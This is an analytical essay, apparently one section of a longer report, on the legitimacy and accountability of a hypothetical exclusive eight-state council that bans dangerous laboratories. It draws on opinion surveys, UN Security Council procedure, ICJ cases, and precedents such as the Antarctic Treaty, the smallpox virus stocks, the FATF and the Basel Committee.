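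Input and output legitimacy could make up for each other in people's opinions even if they do not morally. Experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom on cross-border air pollution in Europe suggest that they do so only to a limited extent. Information about how well an agreement would work hardly changed people's views of the process that produced it. But people were less tolerant of poor results when the process had also been poor.

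If this also holds for the council, people in the 185 states could accept that it reduced the risk and still think they should have had a part in its decisions. The council's closed process would damage its reputation most after a failure, such as a leak from a laboratory it had licensed. A body that had given outsiders a vote might keep their support more easily while it corrected the fault.

### Opinion on international control of AI

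Some recent surveys have asked about artificial intelligence (AI). For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals for governing AI differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

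People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. On average they also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were about a quarter as large. The preference for international rules was strongest for proposals about AI in warfare.

The averages hide differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was weakest in the two leading AI powers, whose participation an international body would most need. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask which states should make the international rules, and Brazilians who chose that option were probably not thinking of a council that Brazil could never join.

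For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an option picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

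Americans gave these answers even though 72% of them rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at six out of ten or higher. Those who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to trust the American government or private firms, while those who cared more about monitoring were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership. But a partnership among the United States and a few allies would also be multinational, so the survey results don't establish whether Americans want a body open to everyone.

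### What governments say about the Security Council

Most UN members have no permanent seat or veto on the Security Council, so their views of it are evidence of how excluded governments judge an institution. Martin Binder and Monika Heupel studied what governments said about the Council in UN General Assembly debates. They found much more criticism than praise, and governments complained mainly about its procedures and less about its results. Tana Johnson, whose research on public opinion Dellmuth and colleagues cite, similarly found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say in decisions.

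Governments have self-interested reasons to complain about procedure. A state that hopes for a permanent seat will naturally say the Security Council needs more members. Diplomats may also find it easier to criticise the veto than to blame a powerful country for a failed peacekeeping mission. Their speeches are still good evidence that many excluded governments consider the Council's rules unfair, even though they accepted those rules when they joined the UN.

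Results can matter more when people feel them directly. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, Martin Edwards found that people judge the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank mainly by what they think these organisations do for their own country's economy. People in the 185 would feel the loss of cheap power every day but would never see the catastrophe the council had prevented. Judging the council by its visible results could therefore make it less popular, even if it did much more good than harm.

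### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests the council's central claim, because the researchers never told people that a body would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. The experiments covered military conflict, climate change and AI in warfare, which are serious dangers, but the researchers did not describe a risk of mass death and ask what people would give up to reduce it.

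The experiments also provide little evidence about exclusion. Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed citizens of Germany, the Philippines and South Africa, which are excluded from veto power in the Security Council, but they asked about confidence in the UN as a whole, and none of their statements mentioned who has a veto. The climate conference included the respondents' own countries, and the two AI surveys did not specify who the members were.

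A better experiment would describe a body like the council and vary three facts at random: whether the respondent's country could vote, whether the body reduced the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3% or had no known effect, and whether independent inspectors had confirmed this. The eight resulting versions would need about 6,400 people, or 800 each, which is close to the group size in the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues. The experiment could show whether a large reduction in risk makes people more willing to accept having no vote, and whether they believe the claim without independent checks.

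### Does an unpopular body work less well?

Dellmuth and colleagues argue that an organisation finds it easier to obtain money, make decisions and secure compliance when people consider it legitimate. This is plausible, but their experiment measured confidence, not compliance, so it does not show whether someone who rates the IMF a seven instead of a six would pay more tax or obey more rules. Governments may also comply because they need an organisation's loans or fear its sanctions, even if their citizens dislike it.

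The effect could be large for the council. Suppose the ban had cut the number of laboratories from 50 to 30, as in the earlier example, but resentment of the council led other states to build ten secret ones that were just as dangerous. The annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the council would lose half its benefit.

The evidence from real organisations is mixed. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer et al., 2022) uses media reports to identify legitimacy crises, meaning intense public challenges to an organisation, among 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. It then examines what happened to each organisation's resources, institutions and ability to make decisions. Some crises weakened the organisation, but others strengthened it, because criticism can also push supporters to defend or reform it. The outcome depended partly on who the critics were and how the organisation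 was designed. The book's closer studies of the WTO and the UN climate convention found both effects.

Criticism can lead to reform, as it did when the European court rulings on terrorism blacklists pushed the Security Council to improve the lists rather than abandon them. The council of eight would be less likely to improve in this way, because the 185 have no court whose rulings the eight must respect.

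It is also hard to tell whether an organisation is failing because people have lost confidence in it or the other way round. More money and staff do not necessarily make it better at its job. The council could survive a crisis with a larger budget and still do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### What opinion can tell us about the right to rule

Public opinion matters morally in part because it affects results. If most states would obey an open treaty but evade the council's ban, that counts in the treaty's favour in a comparison of their benefits. Surveys could help predict such behaviour, but researchers would need to check the predictions against what governments did.

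Surveys can also correct officials' assumptions about what other people want. For example, a survey could ask patients in the 185 states how much extra risk they would accept in return for a treatment. But like consultation, a survey gives people no control over what the council does with their answers.

Public opinion is poor evidence of a body's right to rule when that body controls what people know. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, a single sentence raised confidence by a quarter to half a point. The council could publicise its successful inspections, hide its accidents and become more popular without reducing any risk. Its popularity would be better evidence of its right to rule if people in the 185 states had seen the accident records and heard from its critics before giving their opinion.

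## What can excluded states do to hold such a body to account?

Accountability has three parts: standards that an institution must meet, information about whether it meets them, and a penalty for failing. If the council of eight kept its accident records secret, the 185 excluded states would need a way to make it release them and a way to penalize it for ignoring what the records showed.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) argues that critics are often wrong to call international organisations unaccountable. It says the critics are actually objecting that bodies such as the World Bank answer to their main donors and not to the people their policies affect. Accountability to those people is external accountability, which the 185 want from the council.

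Grant and Keohane count a restraint on power as accountability only if both sides recognise the standards and the right of one side to judge the other. A country that bombs another "to hold it accountable" does not meet this condition. Accountability must also come after the act, as when Congress impeaches an American president for something he has done. A presidential veto does not count, because it prevents an action rather than judging one already taken. The prospect of being judged can still deter abuse.

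### Who is entitled to judge

In what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who gave them power. In their account, Joseph Stiglitz had to resign as the World Bank's chief economist because he had severely antagonised the United States government, which is how this model is supposed to work. In the participation model, power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect. The World Bank has said that public institutions should answer more to poor people, and applying the same logic to the Bank could give poor people more power inside it.

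National elections satisfy both models because the voters who grant power also live under it. The eight governments that created the council grant it power, but people in the other 185 states also live under it. The council could serve those eight governments perfectly and still answer to nobody in the other states.

Delegation does not always require obedience. Governments appoint judges but expect them to apply the law even against the government's wishes. Grant and Keohane call such officials trustees and judge them by the purpose of their office. The council claims to protect the whole world, so even under the delegation model, the 185 excluded states can argue that it should be judged by that purpose. But this argument does not give them any information or any way to penalize the council.

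### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. They leave out elections, which play no part in today's global institutions. The last column of the table covers a state that neither belongs to the body nor funds it.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | Cost to those in power | Open to an excluded state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | Lost career prospects | No |
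| Supervisory | Member states, through a board | Limits on action, loss of office | No |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget cuts | No |
| Legal | Courts | From limits on authority to criminal penalties | Only where a court has jurisdiction |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost sales, dearer capital | Indirectly |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Lost cooperation | Sometimes |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige | Yes |

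Only the council's managers can dismiss its staff, and only the eight sit on its board and pay its bills. Excluded states pay nothing, so they cannot use the threat of withholding money, which can be powerful. The Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* reports that the United States owes the United Nations billions of dollars and that the Secretary-General warned the organisation might run out of cash by mid-2026.

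Market accountability works through customers and investors. In the late 1990s, campaigners criticised Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. The council sells nothing, but shoppers in the 185 states could boycott the companies it licenses. A boycott would hurt a famous brand more than a laboratory supplier unknown to shoppers.

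Peer and reputational pressure is easier to apply but weak against strong states. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that the war was legitimate. Grant and Keohane think a state with great material power and firm support at home can largely ignore such criticism, as the United States did. The eight could probably ignore it too, especially if their voters liked the ban.

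Bad publicity can also punish the wrong conduct. In 1995, Greenpeace claimed that Shell's Brent Spar oil installation contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's own figures. The 185 could make a similar mistake about the council if they had to guess its accident record.

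Grant and Keohane conclude that those who want to hold others to account "need power themselves", and that small, poor countries usually lack it. Courts are the most promising of the seven mechanisms for such countries, because a judge can order a strong party to do what a weak one asks. Most international procedures offer outsiders much less than a court order.

### Speaking at the Security Council

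The UN Charter gives states outside the Security Council three ways to be heard:

- Article 31 lets a UN member join a discussion, without a vote, when the Security Council considers that its interests are specially affected.
- Article 32 requires the Security Council to invite any state that is a party to a dispute under discussion, again without a vote.
- Article 50 gives a state the right to consult the Security Council if measures against another state cause it special economic problems.

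Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, a state outside the Security Council can join a discussion only if the Council decides that the state's interests are specially affected. Article 32 requires the Council to invite the parties to a dispute, but the Council can avoid this by not treating a matter as a dispute. Council members also negotiate many resolutions in private consultations that other states cannot attend, so an invited state may get to speak only after the members have settled the text.

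After the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, Jordan and 20 other states asked under Article 50 of the UN Charter to consult it about their losses. The Council's sanctions committee responded mainly by appealing to other governments and international agencies to help them. Article 50 gave these states a right to raise the problem but no right to compensation.

If the council of eight adopted similar rules, a country accused of running a forbidden laboratory could reply before the eight punished it. This would help, since the eight might be wrong about the facts. But the eight could still hear the reply, publish none of their evidence and impose the penalty anyway.

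### Debating a veto

The General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote, has tried to make the Security Council's permanent members answer for their vetoes. Its April 2022 resolution, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, requires it to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the matter. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly invites the Security Council to submit a report at least 72 hours before the debate.

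The resolution does not oblige a state to explain its veto. But according to *Living with the Veto*, published in March 2026 by the research organisation Security Council Report, every state that had cast one by then had chosen to speak in these debates. The debates therefore produce some information, although a government can present its reasons however it likes.

General Assembly debates on vetoes have had little visible effect on what happens next. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions when permanent members used the veto after the resolution requiring these debates. Fourteen led to a debate, and emergency special sessions dealt with the other six. None of the debates produced a resolution.

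Vetoes have not clearly become rarer either. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. The debates may still have an effect, because the number of vetoes also depends on how many disputed drafts reach a vote.

Supporters have pointed to one possible success. Russia vetoed a resolution on aid deliveries to Syria on 8 July 2022, but the Security Council renewed the deliveries a few days later. Denmark told the Assembly that the "collective voice of conscience" of the ten elected members may have helped. The Assembly did not hold its debate until 21 July, so the debate cannot have caused the renewal, although the prospect of one might have contributed.

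France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the 2022 resolution. Security Council Report suggests that they risked little by doing so. France and the United Kingdom had not used their vetoes since 1989, and many American vetoes concerned Israel, which the Assembly often discussed anyway. The resolution also drew attention to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two months earlier. The three countries might not have supported a measure that threatened states with a real penalty for using the veto.

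The Charter already contains a stricter rule that states mostly ignore. Under Article 27(3), a member of the Security Council that is a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. One scholar counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. The standard is clear and the breaches are public, but states that break the rule face no penalty.

The 185 excluded states could use their votes in the Assembly to set up a body that interviews former laboratory staff and collects evidence of accidents. There is a precedent from December 2016, when vetoes were blocking action on Syria and the Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of serious crimes there for use in trials. The new body would not need the council's permission to exist, although it could not enter the council's laboratories without consent.

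### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed cases against the nine nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* by the law firm Fietta. It claimed that they had failed in their duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. It wanted the Court to order them to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

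The Court can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had done so in advance, but the other six had not and did not agree to be sued.

In October 2016, the International Court of Justice dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight and the President's casting vote decided the outcome. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), a dispute requires evidence that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views.

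Two months before it sued the United Kingdom, the Marshall Islands said at a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The International Court of Justice found that this statement did not establish a dispute between the two countries, because it was too general to identify what the United Kingdom had done wrong and the United Kingdom was not at the conference. The Court also found that the two countries' votes in the General Assembly did not establish a dispute, and that the lawsuit could not create one. One dissenting judge argued that a dispute can take shape during the proceedings.

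An excluded state could avoid this problem by writing to each of the eight governments before it sued, naming the duty each had broken and asking for a reply. Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because a state that fears a case can withdraw its consent. In February 2017, the United Kingdom stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented and took part.

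Even if a state wins in court, the loser may face few consequences. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

### The climate opinion

The Court can also give advisory opinions on legal questions without the consent of the states it might criticise. Only certain UN bodies may request one, but the General Assembly is among them, and the 185 have a large majority there.

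Pacific island states used this route on climate change. The campaign began in 2019 with a group of young law students, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu led the effort to win support, the General Assembly requested an advisory opinion in March 2023, and the Court issued it unanimously in July 2025.

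The campaign group Climate Rights International summarises the opinion in *UN: Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026). The Court found that states' duties go well beyond the climate treaties. Customary law also requires them to take strict care to prevent significant harm across borders. A state that breaches its obligations must stop, and may have to pay compensation. It can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, including when it licenses them to explore for fossil fuels.

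The 185 could ask the Court a similar question about the council. The eight cannot escape a customary duty by leaving it out of their treaty. The reasoning about fossil fuel licences might also extend to licences for dangerous experiments, but the Court might treat a small chance of a vast disaster differently from emissions that are already causing harm.

The climate opinion gave the island states a clearer standard, but it is not binding, so its effect on polluters depends on how others use it. In May 2026, the General Assembly voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to call on states to comply. Early drafts included a strong follow-up process. The final text asks the Secretary-General to report on gaps in climate efforts "without implying any determination of responsibility", and gives him no extra money to do so. France 24's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among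 nations opposing* (2026) reports that major emitters had pressed for a weaker text. The island states had persuaded the world's highest court and most governments, but could not get the UN to officially identify which countries had broken the rules.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success in a court that the Security Council did not control. In October 2001, the Council's sanctions committee put him on a blacklist of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets through a regulation. He challenged the regulation, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled it as far as it concerned him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him, so he could not properly defend himself. The court said it was reviewing a European law, not the Security Council's resolution.

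The European Union then gave him a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010, and the European Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether the stated reasons have a sufficient basis in fact.

If European courts kept striking down the measures that enforced the Security Council's sanctions, the sanctions would have a large gap. In December 2009, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Other governments, including Switzerland's, had also pressed for fairer procedures, so the 2008 judgment was probably not the only cause.

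At first, the Ombudsperson could only collect information and report to the sanctions committee, where a single member could block a removal. Under rules the Security Council adopted in 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after a review under these rules.

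This channel has all three parts of accountability. The right to a defence was the standard, the court demanded reasons and evidence, and the penalty for failing was the loss of the European measure. But it protects only the individuals and organisations on one blacklist, which now also covers Islamic State. People on the Security Council's other blacklists cannot apply to the Ombudsperson, and states cannot use the office to challenge the policy itself.

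A state can sometimes use a foreign court directly. In 2021, the European Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela, a non-member, could challenge the European Union's sanctions against it. Venezuela lost in 2023, but judges with the power to annul the sanctions had heard its case.

If the council of eight froze a foreign hospital's money, the hospital could sue in the member state that held the account. It would need an independent court that was open to foreigners and willing to review national security decisions. The eight could make this harder by moving enforcement to members whose judges rarely rule against the government.

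### Withholding cooperation

Outsiders can also refuse to provide something the body needs. In the Doha Round of trade talks, developing countries would not make agreements unless rich countries made concessions on farm subsidies, which were then seven times as large as all official development aid. Grant and Keohane think this partly explains why the WTO began to move, haltingly, towards restricting the subsidies. They call such pressure a negotiation constraint rather than a form of accountability, because it comes from the need for a deal, not from a recognised right to judge.

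The council needs help from the countries it excludes. Its inspectors have to enter those countries to find hidden laboratories, and customs officers there may be the first to notice a suspicious shipment. If 60 of the 185 states refused to admit inspectors until the council published its members' accident records, the council would lose access to about a third of the countries under its ban. Keeping the records secret would then make the ban harder to enforce. The refusal would also make the 60 states less safe, though they could reduce the danger by admitting inspectors from an independent agency in the meantime. A small state that refused alone would be easy to punish.

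### Cost or explanation?

A speech at the Security Council or a debate after a veto can prompt a government to explain itself, but at most it damages that government's reputation. An advisory opinion clarifies the standard without imposing a penalty. The International Court of Justice can issue binding judgments, but only against states that accept its jurisdiction, and the strongest of them can block enforcement. The body is most likely to face real consequences from courts that can annul its measures and from groups of outsiders that can withhold something it needs.

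An explanation is still useful if someone with more power can act on it. If the council told the General Assembly that it had frozen the hospital's money over a restricted component, the hospital could show a judge that the component belonged to an X-ray machine. An advisory opinion could also give the judge a legal standard to apply.

Courts would probably be better at correcting a mistaken penalty than at controlling the risks the eight allow their own companies to take. The hospital can show a court how much money it has lost. Everyone in the 185 states shares the risk from a licensed experiment, but many courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a particular injury, and there may be no such injury until an accident happens.

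## What has happened with exclusive bodies that already exist?

In Antarctica and in international finance, states left out of an international body have usually gained a place by becoming useful to its members, and rarely by outvoting them. The arrangement for the last smallpox virus is different, because nearly every state can vote on what happens to the virus, although only two countries hold it.

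| Arrangement | Who is inside | What other states lack | Main reason for leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 29 states with substantial research there | A part in the decisions | They do little or no research on the continent |
| Smallpox virus stocks | One laboratory each in the United States and Russia | The live virus | Fewer sites mean fewer chances of escape or theft |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 38 countries and territories and two regional organisations | A part in setting rules against money laundering | Their financial systems matter less to the members |
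| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | A part in writing banking standards | They are not major financial centres |

### Malaysia and the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve countries whose scientists had been working in and around Antarctica signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It covers everything south of 60°S and allows only peaceful activities, as the Malaysian research foundation YPASM explains in *Antarctic Treaty System*. It also freezes seven countries' territorial claims and bans nuclear explosions. Any member of the United Nations can join, but only consultative parties take part in decisions. To become one, a new member must do substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by building a station or sending an expedition, and get the approval of every existing consultative party.

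India tried two ways of gaining influence over Antarctica. A speaker in a later UN General Assembly debate recalled that India had asked the United Nations to debate Antarctica in 1956 and 1958, without success. India then sent an expedition there in 1981, joined the Antarctic Treaty in August 1983 and became a consultative party the next month. Poorer countries could not easily do the same, because few of them can afford polar ships.

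Malaysia chose the United Nations. In 1983 it put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda, and The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* described it as representing many developing countries. In the following session, Antigua and Barbuda asked the UN General Assembly to study how the treaty could be changed to allow universal accession. The Assembly went further in December 1986. According to *Question of Antarctica reviewed for fourth time; Assembly adopts three texts* (1987), it made three requests to the treaty's members:

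- Keep the Secretary-General fully informed.
- Stop negotiating rules for mining.
- Exclude South Africa, then under apartheid, from their meetings.

The critics could win every vote in the General Assembly without changing the members' decisions. The members did not exclude South Africa, and they finished negotiating the mining rules in 1988. Many of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes. The voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1991) shows 94 votes in favour, none against and seven abstentions, but 65 of the 166 UN member states did not vote, including Argentina, Australia and Brazil, which were all consultative parties.

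From 1983 the treaty's members let non-consultative parties attend their meetings, and they later released more of their documents. The mining rules never took effect, because Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. Malaysia's campaign may have contributed to the ban by drawing attention to the negotiations, though its complaint had mainly been about who controlled the continent and its resources. Environmental groups were also campaigning against mining, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 had strengthened their case.

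Malaysia then moved closer to the treaty. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* reports that Malaysian scientists worked in Antarctica as guests of Australia and New Zealand, and that the treaty's members invited Malaysia to their 2002 meeting. In 2005 the General Assembly accepted Malaysian amendments that took Antarctica off the Assembly's agenda for 2008 and ended the Secretary-General's regular reports. Malaysia joined the treaty in October 2011. The Star's *Malaysia accedes to Antarctic Treaty Pact* (2011) says it was the 49th country to do so. The science ministry's statement, MOSTI's *Malaysia attends its inaugural ATCM meeting in Australia*, describes the first meeting Malaysia attended as a party.

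More than a decade later, Malaysia was still a non-consultative party, which can attend meetings but has no part in decisions. It could have had that status in 1983 just by signing the treaty. The main gains from its 28-year campaign were therefore more openness and perhaps some influence on the mining ban, which benefited every outsider.

Antarctica has had no war, no nuclear test and no commercial mine since the treaty took effect. How much the treaty contributed is harder to judge, because mining under the ice would have been extremely expensive anyway. More than half of the world's people live in the 29 consultative parties, but South Africa is the only one in Africa. From 2048, any of the 29, but no other member, can call a conference to review the mining ban.

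The treaty's great advantage over the council of eight is that outsiders can qualify. It also does not bind states that have not joined.

### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Only two official collections of the smallpox virus remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia. Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. In 1978, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the building. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and by the mid-1980s other laboratories had destroyed their known stocks or handed them over.

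Only two countries hold the smallpox virus, but the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, debates whether they should keep it. The arrangement is therefore not an exclusive body in the strict sense.

Much of the detailed supervision falls to a committee of experts. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, its members come from every WHO region and oversee all research with the live virus, which scientists call variola. In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects, which WHO staff then approved. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the main rules:

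- Scientists may use the live virus only in the two high-security laboratories, and only with WHO's permission.
- No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to create live virus from its DNA.

WHO describes these as recommendations for governments to write into their own laws or guidelines, so they are weaker than they sound.

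WHO also sends a team to inspect each laboratory, in principle every two years, and publishes the results. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight inspections in Atlanta and seven in Siberia between March 2009 and May 2026. There were none in Siberia between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. In September 2019 a gas explosion damaged part of VECTOR. Russian authorities said it had not affected any dangerous material, but the next WHO inspection on the list was four years later.

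Inspections cannot find stocks that nobody knows about. The United States had accepted the two-site rule, but in 2014 staff at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. The CDC tested the contents and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

The excluded states have had less success in getting the official stocks destroyed. In 1996 the Assembly decided that the two laboratories should destroy them in June 1999. In 1999 it postponed the destruction to allow more research and set up the advisory committee. In 2011 it repeated that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no date. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a "stormy" debate in which the United States and Russia wanted to keep their samples and other countries wanted them destroyed. American plans to engineer the virus had already alarmed many governments in 2005, according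 to Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication*.

The two holders have got what they wanted, partly by persuading experts from other regions. In 2018 most of the committee thought that scientists still needed the virus to develop antiviral drugs, but not for vaccine work beyond the studies already approved. The committee has since agreed by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus. The Assembly endorsed that advice in 2024 and plans to review the question by 2029.

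Campaigners still want the stocks destroyed. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* argues that if they had been destroyed in 1996, nobody could now rebuild the virus from its genetic code, because scientists had not yet sequenced it. That is mistaken, since researchers had published complete sequences by 1994. The movement's claim that the two laboratories carry some risk is better supported. But destroying the stocks would no longer remove the danger. In 2016 the committee heard that scientists had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA, and similar methods could recreate smallpox without a sample.

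No known smallpox outbreak has occurred since eradication, but that is little evidence of how much the two-site rule reduced the risk. The research has had clearer benefits. In 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug against smallpox, and some smallpox vaccines also protect against mpox, a related disease. WHO's *Progress reports* records that member states wanted the benefits of this research to be "accessible to all". Mpox has circulated in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for decades, and the country had a vote on decisions about the smallpox virus. Yet it received its first vaccine doses only in September 2024, two years after many richer countries had begun vaccinating.

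In January 2026 the United States left WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives the organisation's handling of Covid-19 as one reason. In March, twenty U.S. senators (2026) asked the government whether it would still accept WHO oversight of American smallpox stocks, and whether CDC staff could still join inspections in Russia. The senators warned that American non-compliance could give Russia an excuse not to comply either.

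WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta six weeks later. WHO (2026) reports that they found no problem needing immediate correction but asked for an action plan. Inspectors had visited VECTOR the previous November. Inspections therefore continued after the withdrawal, at least for one round, but the Atlanta visit depended on the consent of the United States, which was no longer a WHO member.

### Rules for other people's banks

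The FATF and the Basel Committee cannot make binding law, but even non-member countries follow their standards because banks, investors and foreign regulators penalise those that don't.

The seven largest Western economies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also fights the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and several small islands. None of them was a member. After the FATF called for penalties against Nauru, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, Nauru closed some 400 shell banks and came off the list in 2005. Russia improved its laws, came off the list in 2002 and became a member the next year.

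The FATF now keeps two lists. It asks governments to take strong measures against the few countries on its "black list", and it monitors those on its "grey list" while they correct agreed weaknesses. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks may check payments involving a listed country more closely or stop doing business there. The council of eight could do something similar if it replaced its ban with the threat of lost trade.

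Nine regional bodies extend the system to more than 200 jurisdictions. They assess their own members against the FATF's standards and can speak at its meetings, but only FATF members set the standards. A country in West Africa may therefore help judge its neighbours under rules it had no vote on. In 2024 the FATF began inviting some of these non-member countries to attend as guests.

The Financial Action Task Force has become more even-handed. It has begun to apply its criteria to its own members, putting Turkey on the grey list in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2024 it changed the criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the poorest countries more time to improve. Outsiders still did not control the criteria.

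Central banks in the main Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after a German bank collapsed. Its best-known standard, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their loans, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, and most of them had no part in writing it.

Under the committee's risk weights, loans to governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, generally counted as free of risk. A bank that lent $100 million to Turkey, an OECD member, needed no capital against the loan. If it lent the same amount in dollars to Chile, which was outside the OECD until 2010, it needed $8 million, even if Chile was the safer borrower. The committee dropped this distinction in 2004, before it admitted any developing countries, so outside criticism and the rule's obvious flaws may have been enough to bring about the change.

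After the financial crisis of 2008, the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, called for broader membership. In 2009 the committee grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions, and Brazil, China, India and South Africa were among the new members. The crisis had begun in existing member countries, which made it harder for them to claim that they knew best. They also needed the large developing economies to carry out any new rules.

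*Accordion Governance* (2019), by the international lawyer Ayelet Berman, describes a wider trend of this kind, in which participation in international rule-making shrank and then widened again. After the Second World War, governments set up organisations with broad membership. From the 1990s, developed countries increasingly made rules in smaller clubs instead, leaving developing countries with what Berman calls a "participation gap". More recently, the clubs have admitted some of the countries they had left out.

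Enlargement has narrowed the gap mainly for large economies. As of 2025, South Africa was the only African member of the FATF and of the Basel Committee, and the only African consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty. A small, poor country might have been better off under the older organisations, where it at least had a seat.

The results are mixed as well. Banks probably hold more capital than they would have without common standards, but those standards did not prevent the 2008 crisis. The FATF has persuaded most countries to pass laws against money laundering. It is much harder to show that laundering has decreased, because it is done in secret.

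### Do clubs admit the competent or the friendly?

Evidence from economic organisations gives the 185 excluded states some reason to doubt any claim by the eight that they would admit every state able to handle the technology safely. *Who Joins the Club* (Davis, 2025) summarises research on more than 200 such organisations. States were significantly more likely to be members if they were allied with the existing members or voted like them at the United Nations. Trade ties also mattered, but political alignment predicted membership better than economic policy or the quality of government did.

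Most organisations let members vote on each applicant, often by unanimity or a large majority, and few require a standard test of compliance. These vague rules let members admit allies faster and on easier terms, and they tend to do so. Davis gives the example of Japan and South Korea, which had help joining the trade system as Cold War allies, while China and the Soviet Union stayed outside for decades.

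Alignment is a poor measure of laboratory safety, even if states may have good reasons to trust their allies to keep promises. If the council admitted a careless ally and refused a careful rival, it might increase the risk even as its membership grew. Davis finds that expulsions are rare, so the mistake would also be hard to undo. In 2023 the FATF suspended Russia over its invasion of Ukraine but did not expel it.

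A published standard reduces this discretion but does not remove it. In 2024 the consultative parties to the Antarctic Treaty could not agree to grant consultative status to either Canada or Belarus. They decide by consensus, so a single objector can keep an applicant waiting regardless of its research record.

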